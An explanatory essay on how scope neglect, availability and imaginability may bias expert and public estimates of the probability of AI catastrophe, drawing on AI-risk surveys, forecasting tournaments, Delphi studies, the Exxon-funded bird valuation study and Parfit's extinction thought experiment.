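# Scope Neglect, Availability and Imaginability in Judgments of AI Catastrophe

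## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are collected, and where bias can enter

People often respond too weakly to a disaster's size, duration or breadth when they judge it, which psychologists call scope neglect. They also tend to think an event likely when examples come easily to mind (availability) or when they can easily imagine how it would happen (imaginability). There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm caused by AI, to count, so estimates of its probability come from human judgment, and these tendencies can bias them.

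In September 2026 one such probability reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon publicly. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger as saying that AI "could kill all humans" and that the chance is ">10% within the next decade".

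Hubinger's sentence gives an outcome and a deadline but no method. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things a probability can rest on. Insurers use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Astronomers estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact by extending a physical model from thousands of small impacts to the large ones nobody has seen. Without similar cases or a model, a forecaster can only report a personal degree of belief, and Narayanan and Kapoor put every estimate of extinction by AI in this last group. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, seems to partly agree. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

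Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on such numbers. The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, answers in its *FAQ* that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on a guess about how much harm it will do. AI Impacts prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of whoever decides. That seems right, but relying on these guesses makes their quality matter more.

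### Surveys, tournaments and Delphi studies

In a one-off survey, each person answers once and alone. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that worry about AI would not affect who took part. Each respondent then saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about future AI advances in general, another was about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third was about AI advances within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Such a survey reaches far beyond the small community that works on AI risk, but respondents spend about 15 minutes on it, which leaves little time for any one question.

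Forecasting tournaments and panels involve fewer people but require more work from each. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) worked through four stages of individual and group deliberation. Because the contest was about the year 2100, the organisers could not wait for the outcome before paying the winners. They used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this makes the medians from an earlier tournament an obvious target, whether or not they are accurate.

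The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions in waves. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave of May and June 2026. Since September 2026, the institute has also collected forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and before each new round they see the group's previous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. Anonymity should make experts less likely to defer to famous names, but it doesn't stop them from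 shifting toward the group's answers, which they saw in a histogram. The organisers also filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, so it was easiest to leave them unchanged.

The word "catastrophe" changes meaning from one of these exercises to the next.

| Source | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Death of all humans | Ten years |
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or permanent disempowerment of similar severity | None, or 100 years |
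| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, larger event | Over 10% of the people living at the start of some five-year window dead by its close | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or the collapse of democracy worldwide | Late 2030 |

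Differences in how the event is defined can change an estimate more than most disagreements between people do. In the same wave of the panel, the median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and, according to the institute's AIRO announcement, gave the larger one 2%. A $100 billion loss is enough for a "catastrophic" outcome in the Delphi study and for the panel's smaller event, but the two death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year.

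### From the question to the published number

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into comprehension, retrieval from memory, judgment and response. *Best practice versus actual practice*, an audit of questionnaires in medical education, notes that error can enter at each step. Two more steps follow the response, combining the answers and publishing the result.

A machine-learning researcher answering the extinction question in the AI Impacts survey has to decide what "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers. Ordinary questionnaires have the same problem. *What do you think it means?*, a guide to testing questions, gives the example of asking people how many days they have "recently" spent in "training", when they may not know what counts as either. AI Impacts says it does not know which outcomes its respondents had in mind, and some of them wrote in harms other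 than extinction. This ambiguity can lead to scope neglect, because a respondent who reads the phrase as "something terrible" may give the same probability for a million deaths as for eight billion.

Next she searches her memory, where she will find no instance of the event itself, only things that resemble it or hint at it, such as a recent security incident, a colleague's warning or a film. Availability favours the recent or vivid ones. She may also construct a scenario, and then imaginability favours outcomes that are easy to tell as a story. Saeri and colleagues suspect this in their own data. They warn that experts may picture a security disaster more readily than a gradual social or economic decline, and that two experts who rated the same risk may have imagined different routes to it. In the LEAP panel, some forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI said one reason was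 that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. That may only be shorthand for an argument about how deeply AI will enter everything, but if they meant it literally, they were using imaginability as evidence.

Respondents form a feeling of likelihood from this material, and the way the question divides up the possibilities can shift it. Listing the ways AI might kill people tends to raise the total probability they judge it to have (the unpacking effect). They then have to turn that feeling into a number, and the response format affects which number they give. AI Impacts let respondents type any figure, while Saeri and colleagues had theirs spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no opinion who shared the points out evenly would have reported a 20% chance of catastrophe. The pull towards such equal shares is called partition dependence.

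The result also depends on how researchers combine the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a Harvard audience with respondents to one version of the AI Impacts question, whose answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are valid summaries, but the median ignores how extreme the highest answers are, while the mean gives them a great deal of weight. Averaging also cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If most respondents have read the same scenarios, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate that still contains their shared error. Selection has a similar effect, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than those who do not.

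Publication can change the estimate again. Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", and CBS News kept "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but Maxwell (2026) dropped it in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but a few paragraphs later gives its deadline as 2030. This puts a decade's risk into little more than four years, which more than doubles the risk per year. Specialists make similar mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO announcement reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

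### How likely, and how much it matters

How likely a catastrophe is and how much its size should weigh in a decision are separate questions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) combines the two when he observes that mathematicians who cut the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation multiplies a probability (0.001) by a size (somewhat over eight billion people). Someone can accept the probability and still feel that losing eight billion people is hardly worse than a disaster a thousandth as large. This is scope neglect in its original form, which concerns importance rather than likelihood.

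Respondents should usually give a lower probability when the question sets a higher threshold for the size of a catastrophe, because fewer possible events reach it. A respondent whose estimate barely falls as the threshold rises is neglecting scope. The same insensitivity to size can therefore lead a person to care too little about extinction and also give it too high a probability.

People also let their views about what a risk demands, or whether it is tolerable, affect their judgment of how likely it is. Gowers admits to having avoided the subject for fear that an honest answer would bring moral duties. That fear gives a person a motive to find the probability low, while an activist has a motive to find it high. Axios describes a related confusion among readers. Inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside hear a level of danger that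 they would never accept from an aircraft. Their reaction concerns how much risk is tolerable and gives no reason to think that 10% is too high or too low.

The Delphi study may show the same gap. It asked experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, and overreliance on AI ranked 8th of 24, but it ranked 20th by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks were more salient, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale left out. The comparison is loose because every expert answered the question about concern, but only those with relevant knowledge rated severity.

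### What "bias" means when the event has never happened

Bias in everyday forecasts can be checked against outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with Hubinger's estimate, and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their averages as summaries of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies.

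A good record on other questions gives only limited assurance that a forecaster's estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and are graded by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

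The number needed depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters predict the same events, the same arithmetic gives about 80,000, and if every event also has a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Skill with rare events is therefore measurable in principle. Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller AI-related losses, which people will be able to observe, but skill on those may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. Alexander (2026) raises the same doubt about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how much their performance drops on other kinds of questions.

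Two tests of these probabilities can be applied without knowing whether a catastrophe happens. One is coherence, which means that a person's probabilities agree with one another and with the rules of probability. If event A cannot happen without event B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, the chance of extinction within 100 years cannot exceed the chance of extinction ever, and the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI cannot exceed the chance of one from any cause. The LEAP panel answered both questions about global catastrophe, so anyone with the individual answers can look for violations. AI Impacts relies on the same rule when it infers that researchers who give 5% for extinction within 100 years must give at least 5% over all time. But each of its respondents saw only one version of the question, so its survey could reveal a contradiction between groups but not within one person's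 answers.

The other test is whether answers change with details that should make no difference, such as whether the form asks for a percentage or for "1 in X". This test works only if those details really are irrelevant. The organisers of the Harvard event used the AI Impacts question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked people who had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. Their median fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% for the researchers. The ranges should not matter, but the added word may describe a different future and the audience was a different population, so we cannot tell from the gap how much of it is due to bias.

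Both tests can show that there is an error without showing where it is. A person who gives 90% to every version of the question is coherent but can still be wrong. When similar people give different numbers in two formats, at least one set of numbers is off, but the difference alone doesn't show which. AI Impacts makes this point about an experiment in which a new format dramatically lowered extinction estimates. The lower answers might be better, or the new format might have introduced its own distortion.

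## Why larger losses do not feel proportionally worse

The best-known evidence of scope neglect comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The company faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists use the term "nonuse value" for what such wildlife is worth to people who make no use of it. They measure it by contingent valuation, a survey method in which respondents read about a programme and state how much they would pay for it. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit organisation, to test how accurate the answers are.

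### The bird study

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, recruited shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The shoppers read about waste-oil ponds in the south-western United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die, and about a proposed rule requiring covers on the ponds. Depending on their group, they read that the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 bird deaths a year. The groups offered mean payments of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in each group.

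William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. The result impressed an expert panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In 1993 the panel recommended a "scope test" for surveys of this kind, in which independent groups value losses of different sizes and their payments should differ.

Each group gave just under 300 usable answers, ranging from nothing to $1,000 or more, so the means are imprecise. After adjusting for respondents' characteristics, the better-fitting of the team's two models estimated the payments at $59, $59 and $71. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that the groups would have to be at least twice as large for gaps of that size to be statistically significant. The study does not rule out an effect of the number of birds, but any effect was tiny compared with the hundredfold difference in that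 number.

Scope elasticity puts a number on this. It is the percentage by which payment rises for each 1% increase in the size of what people are paying for. Between two sizes Q₁ and Q₂, with payments W₁ and W₂, it is

E = ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

An elasticity of 1 means that payment rises in proportion to size, and 0 means that payment does not change with size. Between the smallest and largest numbers of birds, E = ln(88/80) / ln(100) = 0.095 / 4.605, or about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds raises the payment by less than 1.5%. The team's other model, which gave the widest gap ($81 against $123), has an elasticity of only 0.09.

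### Why the payments barely moved

One explanation is that people judge the problem by a single typical image. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, treat such dollar answers as expressions of an attitude and say this helps explain insensitivity to scope. A shopper who reads about the ponds might picture one bird soaked in oil, and her feeling about that bird determines how much she offers to pay. She pictures much the same thing for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so she offers about the same amount.

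Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier argued that people in these surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause. In a telephone survey, one group said they would pay an average of $136 for better environmental services, a category meant to include disaster preparedness. Another group offered $152 for disaster preparedness alone, and a third offered $123 for rescue equipment and personnel, which are part of preparedness. Yet when people in the first group divided up their $136, they assigned just $14 to rescue. This is what one would expect if each group was paying for moral satisfaction. However, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) objects that people who hear "environmental services" have little reason to think of disaster preparedness, so they may not have been valuing the larger package.

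The size may also be hard to judge. Few shoppers know whether 20,000 is a large number of waterfowl. Christopher Hsee, a psychologist who studies judgment and choice, has argued that people give little weight to a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with. In separate evaluation, each person judges one version of a case, as in the bird study. In joint evaluation, the same person judges several versions side by side and can tell which number is large. Kevin Boyle, a member of the bird-study team, makes a similar point in a foreword to the 2010 edition. Shoppers can normally see the alternatives before they choose, so survey respondents who see only one version have a harder task than people buying in a market.

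Sceptics of joint evaluation reply that respondents who see several sizes will offer more for the larger one just to look consistent. That may be one reason, but it can't be the only one. Carson describes a survey in which people valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They put a high value on the first rise and a higher one on the second, but valued the third much less because it would topple many of the rock towers the lake is famous for. They were evidently thinking about what the extra water would do.

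The last explanation is that feelings respond less and less to each additional victim. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, compare this to the senses. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and none in a bright one. Psychologists often describe such responses with a power curve:

v(N) = N^b

Here N is the number of deaths, v(N) is how large the loss seems, and b is a number that is usually below 1. On this curve b is also the scope elasticity. Earlier experiments on how people perceive the death tolls of wars gave b = 0.32. A war with nine times as many deaths then seems 9^0.32, or about twice, as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues print "about three times", which would need b = 0.5.)

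The same curve makes the value of saving a life depend on how many other people are dying. Suppose two programmes each save 1,000 people, one by cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 and the other by cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. With b = 0.32, felt loss falls from 11.4 to 9.1 in the smaller disaster, a drop of about 2.3, and from 39.7 to 39.6 in the larger one, a drop of about 0.13. The first programme therefore seems almost 18 times as valuable.

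Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, suggests that the curve arises because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so many remembered events fall between 10 and 20 deaths and hardly any between 100,000 and 200,000. An increase from 10 to 20 deaths would therefore matter a good deal to people, and an increase from 100,000 to 200,000 would matter less. Olivola expects sensitivity to vary between countries for the same reason, since some have seen far more mass deaths than others.

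When the war experiments presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, b rose to 0.99, which is almost proportional. The curve therefore cannot be a fixed property of the mind. It also does not fully explain the bird study. With b = 0.32, a group that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds should pay about $350 for 200,000. Something else must have kept the payments down, perhaps the lack of a comparison or people's sense of what a decent contribution is.

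### The economists' reply

Carson, an economist who uses contingent valuation, argues that surveys can produce insensitivity to scope but need not. Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and the payments differed significantly. Nineteen of them concerned things with substantial nonuse value, such as old-growth forests, wetlands and sea turtles. Carson found only a handful of studies that clearly failed to show a difference.

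The surveys that failed tended to have small samples, poor descriptions, or quick interviews by telephone or in shopping malls. In some, respondents did not believe the larger programme would work. In a survey about Kentucky horse farms, people offered less to preserve all of them than to preserve 75%, probably because saving every farm seemed implausible. Respondents may also see no difference between two programmes. If one group is asked to pay to protect a habitat for five endangered species and another to protect the same habitat for two, the second group may reasonably assume that the other three species will benefit as well. Better design can help. In one study of information about toxic chemicals in fish, payments differed only after the researcher made the questionnaire clearer.

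Carson finds similar faults in the bird study. The shoppers saw both the number of birds and its share of the population, given as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small numbers. A few very large payments also made the means erratic. When Carson used a version of the data without the extreme payments, the link between the number of birds and the payment became statistically significant. Even then, the fitted payment rises only from about $48 to $64, a third more for a hundred times as many birds. Carson concedes that the study should probably count as evidence for insensitivity.

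The 30 studies contradict the claim that size never matters, but they do not show that it matters enough. A scope test checks only whether people offer more for a larger good, and Carson points out that it does not specify how much more. In another Exxon-funded study, respondents offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect 57 areas with roughly ten times the land. That difference is highly significant, but the elasticity is only about 0.44, where 0 would mean that size had no effect and 1 would mean that offers rose in proportion to the land protected.

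After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, researchers again debated how large a response to scope is adequate. In 2012, Desvousges and two co-authors proposed an "adding-up" test. It requires the amount people would pay for a whole programme to equal the amount they would pay for one part, plus the amount they would pay for the rest once they had that part. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, considers this a flawed measure of whether an effect is large enough to matter, and recommends scope elasticity instead. The elasticities Whitehead calculated from several studies all fell within the range a simulation had suggested was plausible.

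In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) show that measured sensitivity to scope can depend on how survey answers are analysed. They asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four sizes. In the initial analysis, the only significant difference was between the average for a small spill (1,086 kroner) and the average for a very large one (1,869 kroner). Answers were more sensitive to spill size once they accounted for how likely respondents thought the prevention programme was to work and excluded some people based on follow-up questions. They conclude that failing a scope test does not by itself make a survey invalid.

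There may be no correct answer to how steeply willingness to pay should rise with the number of birds saved. Someone who cares about a species' survival, and learns that even 200,000 deaths are only 2% of the population, can reasonably offer little more to prevent them than to prevent 2,000. This is a much weaker defence of scope neglect when the victims are people.

### When the victims are people

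Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues start from the principle that saving a given number of people has the same value however many others are in danger. In 1994 they asked 54 students to compare aid programmes that a poor country's government could fund. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with the same road-building and employment programmes, but not with the other water programme, and favoured the small-camp programme more strongly. When then asked directly where it was better to save 4,500 lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger.

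In another experiment, 162 students judged whether to send a camp a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded students who thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp. The rest rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones, and would have sent the plane 93% of the time to a small camp and 59% of the time to a large one. They marked down large camps that already had most of the clean water they needed just as much as large camps that had hardly any. This suggests that the gap was not due to practical worries, such as riots over scarce water in a crowded camp, which should have mattered most where water was scarcest.

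Another 165 students set the minimum number of lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) puts the implied price of a life at $1,111 for the smaller disease and $100 for the larger. The median was only 100 lives among the 28% who set the same minimum for every disease.

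That task may exaggerate the numbing, because students could have read it as asking what makes a treatment good, and doctors often judge treatments by the share of patients they cure. The same students later saw all three treatments together, with the number of deaths each would prevent. Most then ranked them by lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. Side-by-side comparison reduced the effect here, as one would expect if large numbers are hard to judge alone.

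Slovic believes that concern can even shrink as the number of victims grows, which he sums up as "the more who die, the less we care". The evidence for this stronger claim is poor. Slovic relies partly on *The "identified victim" effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), which reported that people gave more to a single sick child than to a group of eight who needed the same total sum, and linked this to people's stronger response to a single, identified victim. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the experiments with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people would contribute more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

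The identifiable victim effect, a closely related finding, has also failed to replicate. It is the tendency to give more to a particular person, often with a name and a photograph, than to people who appear only as a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that explaining this inconsistency to donors made them give less to identifiable victims without giving more to statistical ones. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reran the study on a large scale and found no sign of the effect. They estimated that it explained none of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.3%.

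These failures do not refute the refugee experiments, which tested numbers and proportions and had no named victims. Jenni and Loewenstein had concluded that people favour identified victims mainly because a rescuer can usually save a high proportion of an identified group, often everyone in it, and less because the victims are identified. The preference for saving a large share of a small group therefore has better support than the popular idea that one identified victim moves people more than a million deaths.

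Slovic also sees numbing in the history of nuclear planning. Between 1955 and 1961, the expected death toll of the US war plan rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked among the planners, recalled that nobody had judged the increase necessary. It came from using hydrogen bombs against the same targets because the bombs were available. Numbing would explain why nobody objected, but so would secrecy, hatred of the enemy or a belief that bigger threats deter better. One historical case cannot distinguish between these explanations.

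### The last fraction of humanity

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the death of everyone would end human history and prevent all the lives that might have followed.

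Schubert, Caviola and Faber turned this into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace sounds attractive in itself, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was greater. The experimenters counted participants who chose the gap between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

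Each participant read one randomly assigned version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third kept the original outcomes but added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. In the "utopia" version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what share of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

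| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put extinction risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. The last column comes from only 71 people, whom the experimenters recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. Among the public, every change of version produced a statistically significant increase in the share, except the sterility version in the US, where the increase could have been chance.

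Schubert and colleagues interpret the original answers as a focus on immediate death and suffering combined with neglect of the long term, which differs from what happened in the bird study. In a world of eight billion people, 6.4 billion more people die in a catastrophe that kills 80% than in no catastrophe, and 1.6 billion more die if it kills everyone. Someone who counts every living person equally should therefore say that the first difference is greater, as most participants did. A numbed person would give the same answer, because with b = 0.32 the first 80% of deaths accounts for 93% of the felt loss, so the experiment does not distinguish careful counting from numbing. The majority's answer can count as insensitivity to scope only if the scope includes people who have not been born.

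Whether people should count the loss of future generations when they judge extinction is a moral question. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, note that some ethical theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it would cause, while others also count the loss of humanity's future. On the first kind of theory, the usual answer is not a mistake, and many participants may hold something like that view. Parfit's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked a separate American sample of 183 people whether it does, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

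The effects of the prompts are also ambiguous. The reminder may have drawn attention to something people had overlooked and would care about on reflection, or participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the experimenters wanted. The utopia version changed the facts of the scenario, and people can reasonably regret losing a wonderful future more than an ordinary one. Schubert and colleagues say only that the original answers may not reflect people's considered views. They also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence that careful thought leads people to that view, but reflective people may also have different values.

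People do mention the future when asked for their reasons. American participants in a study by Coleman and colleagues most strongly supported three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. But when another American sample ranked eight public issues, extinction came below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

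Coleman and colleagues tested whether a comparison would make the stakes clearer. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a threat to everyone in a city of one million. Answering about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. This is an effect of joint evaluation, but a modest one. If only the number of deaths mattered, a threat to eight billion people should need a probability 8,000 times lower than a threat to the city. Even a 9.5% chance of extinction amounts to 760 million expected deaths. The comparison also did not clearly change people's priorities. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores meant that preventing extinction should take priority over issues such as healthcare, the two groups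 averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These thresholds are percentages, but they measure how much extinction matters to people, not how likely they think it is. The bird, refugee and Parfit experiments did not ask for the probability of a disaster, because the scenarios specified how many would die or could be saved. A person could offer the same $25 to save any number of birds and still forecast oil spills accurately. Coleman and colleagues taught another group to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The group's priorities stayed the same, but its median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the lesson.

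## Whether probabilities respond to how soon, how many and how broadly defined

The people who valued birds or refugees knew the size of the loss and had to decide how much it mattered. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is instead given a deadline, a minimum amount of harm and a range of causes, and their probability should usually change when any of these changes.

Coherence settles the direction. A catastrophe cannot become less likely when the deadline is later, the death threshold lower or the definition broader. If T is the date of the catastrophe and N is the number of deaths, then

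P(T ≤ 2050) ≤ P(T ≤ 2100) and P(N ≥ 1 billion) ≤ P(N ≥ 1 million)

These rules leave the size of the change open. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance in the next decade and a 10% chance in the next century has broken neither of them, and may simply think that AI will kill everyone soon or not at all. To say how much a probability should rise with time, one needs an assumption about the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance that the event happens within n years is

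P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance per decade becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over a century. Forecasters need not assume that the hazard from AI is constant, but they should be able to explain numbers that are far from this pattern. It is harder to say how steeply the probability should fall as the death threshold rises, because that depends on how often small disasters grow into large ones, and nobody knows how often that would happen with AI.

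### The fall of Assad

In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment on deadlines. In early 2012, a forecaster estimating the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall might have weighed its well-armed supporters and foreign allies against the defections from its army. If the arguments seemed evenly balanced, the forecaster might have settled on 50% without considering the deadline. Daniel Kahneman predicted that most people would do this, ignoring the length of time just as the mall shoppers had ignored the number of birds.

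The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested the prediction with participants in a forecasting tournament. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

Both pairs of numbers obey the rule, since even 41% is more than 40%, but the ordinary forecasters' answers are suspicious. If the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and a 41% chance of falling within six, then a regime that survived the first three had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. It is hard to think of a reason for such a sudden drop. With a constant hazard, 40% over three months would become 64% over six. The same calculation turns the superforecasters' 15% into 28%, not far from the 24% they gave.

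The Assad question was an extreme case. On other questions that Mellers and her colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters were sensitive to scope, but less than they should have been. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) define scope sensitivity as adjusting probabilities correctly for differences in region, time and quantity, and they attribute superforecasters' success partly to this skill. The tournaments chose the most accurate 2% of participants each year as superforecasters, which would tend to exclude people who ignored deadlines. Superforecasters also worked in teams that shared a lot of information, so some of them may have learned the skill from teammates. They showed it on political questions with deadlines a few months away, and may not have it for questions about 2100.

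An AI researcher could easily make the same mistake as ordinary forecasters. Suppose she is asked how likely extinction is by 2036. She weighs the arguments for and against AI being dangerous, finds the danger real but unlikely, and answers 10%, but she would have given the same answer for 2126. This insensitivity to deadlines can bias an estimate in either direction. If 10% is her view of the century, she has overstated the risk for the decade, and if it is her view of the decade, she has probably understated the risk for the century.

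### Three wordings of the extinction question

The 2023 AI Impacts survey allows a similar comparison between groups, because each researcher was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The medians and means below are from the survey's 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the last column is from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which has the same title.

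| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The deadline moved the answers slightly in the direction logic allows. The answers varied widely, with standard deviations between 22 and 26 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a 1.8-point gap between the means about one time in ten. It would produce the six-point gap in the last column only once or twice in a hundred, so the deadline probably had some effect. A small effect may also be correct, because a researcher who expects AI to become either dangerous or safe within a few decades should give almost the same answer with and without a 100-year limit.

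The question about control does breach the rule. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Yet researchers who saw the narrower question gave a mean probability 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had far fewer respondents but found a gap in the same direction, 20.5% for the narrower question against 15.7% for the broader one.

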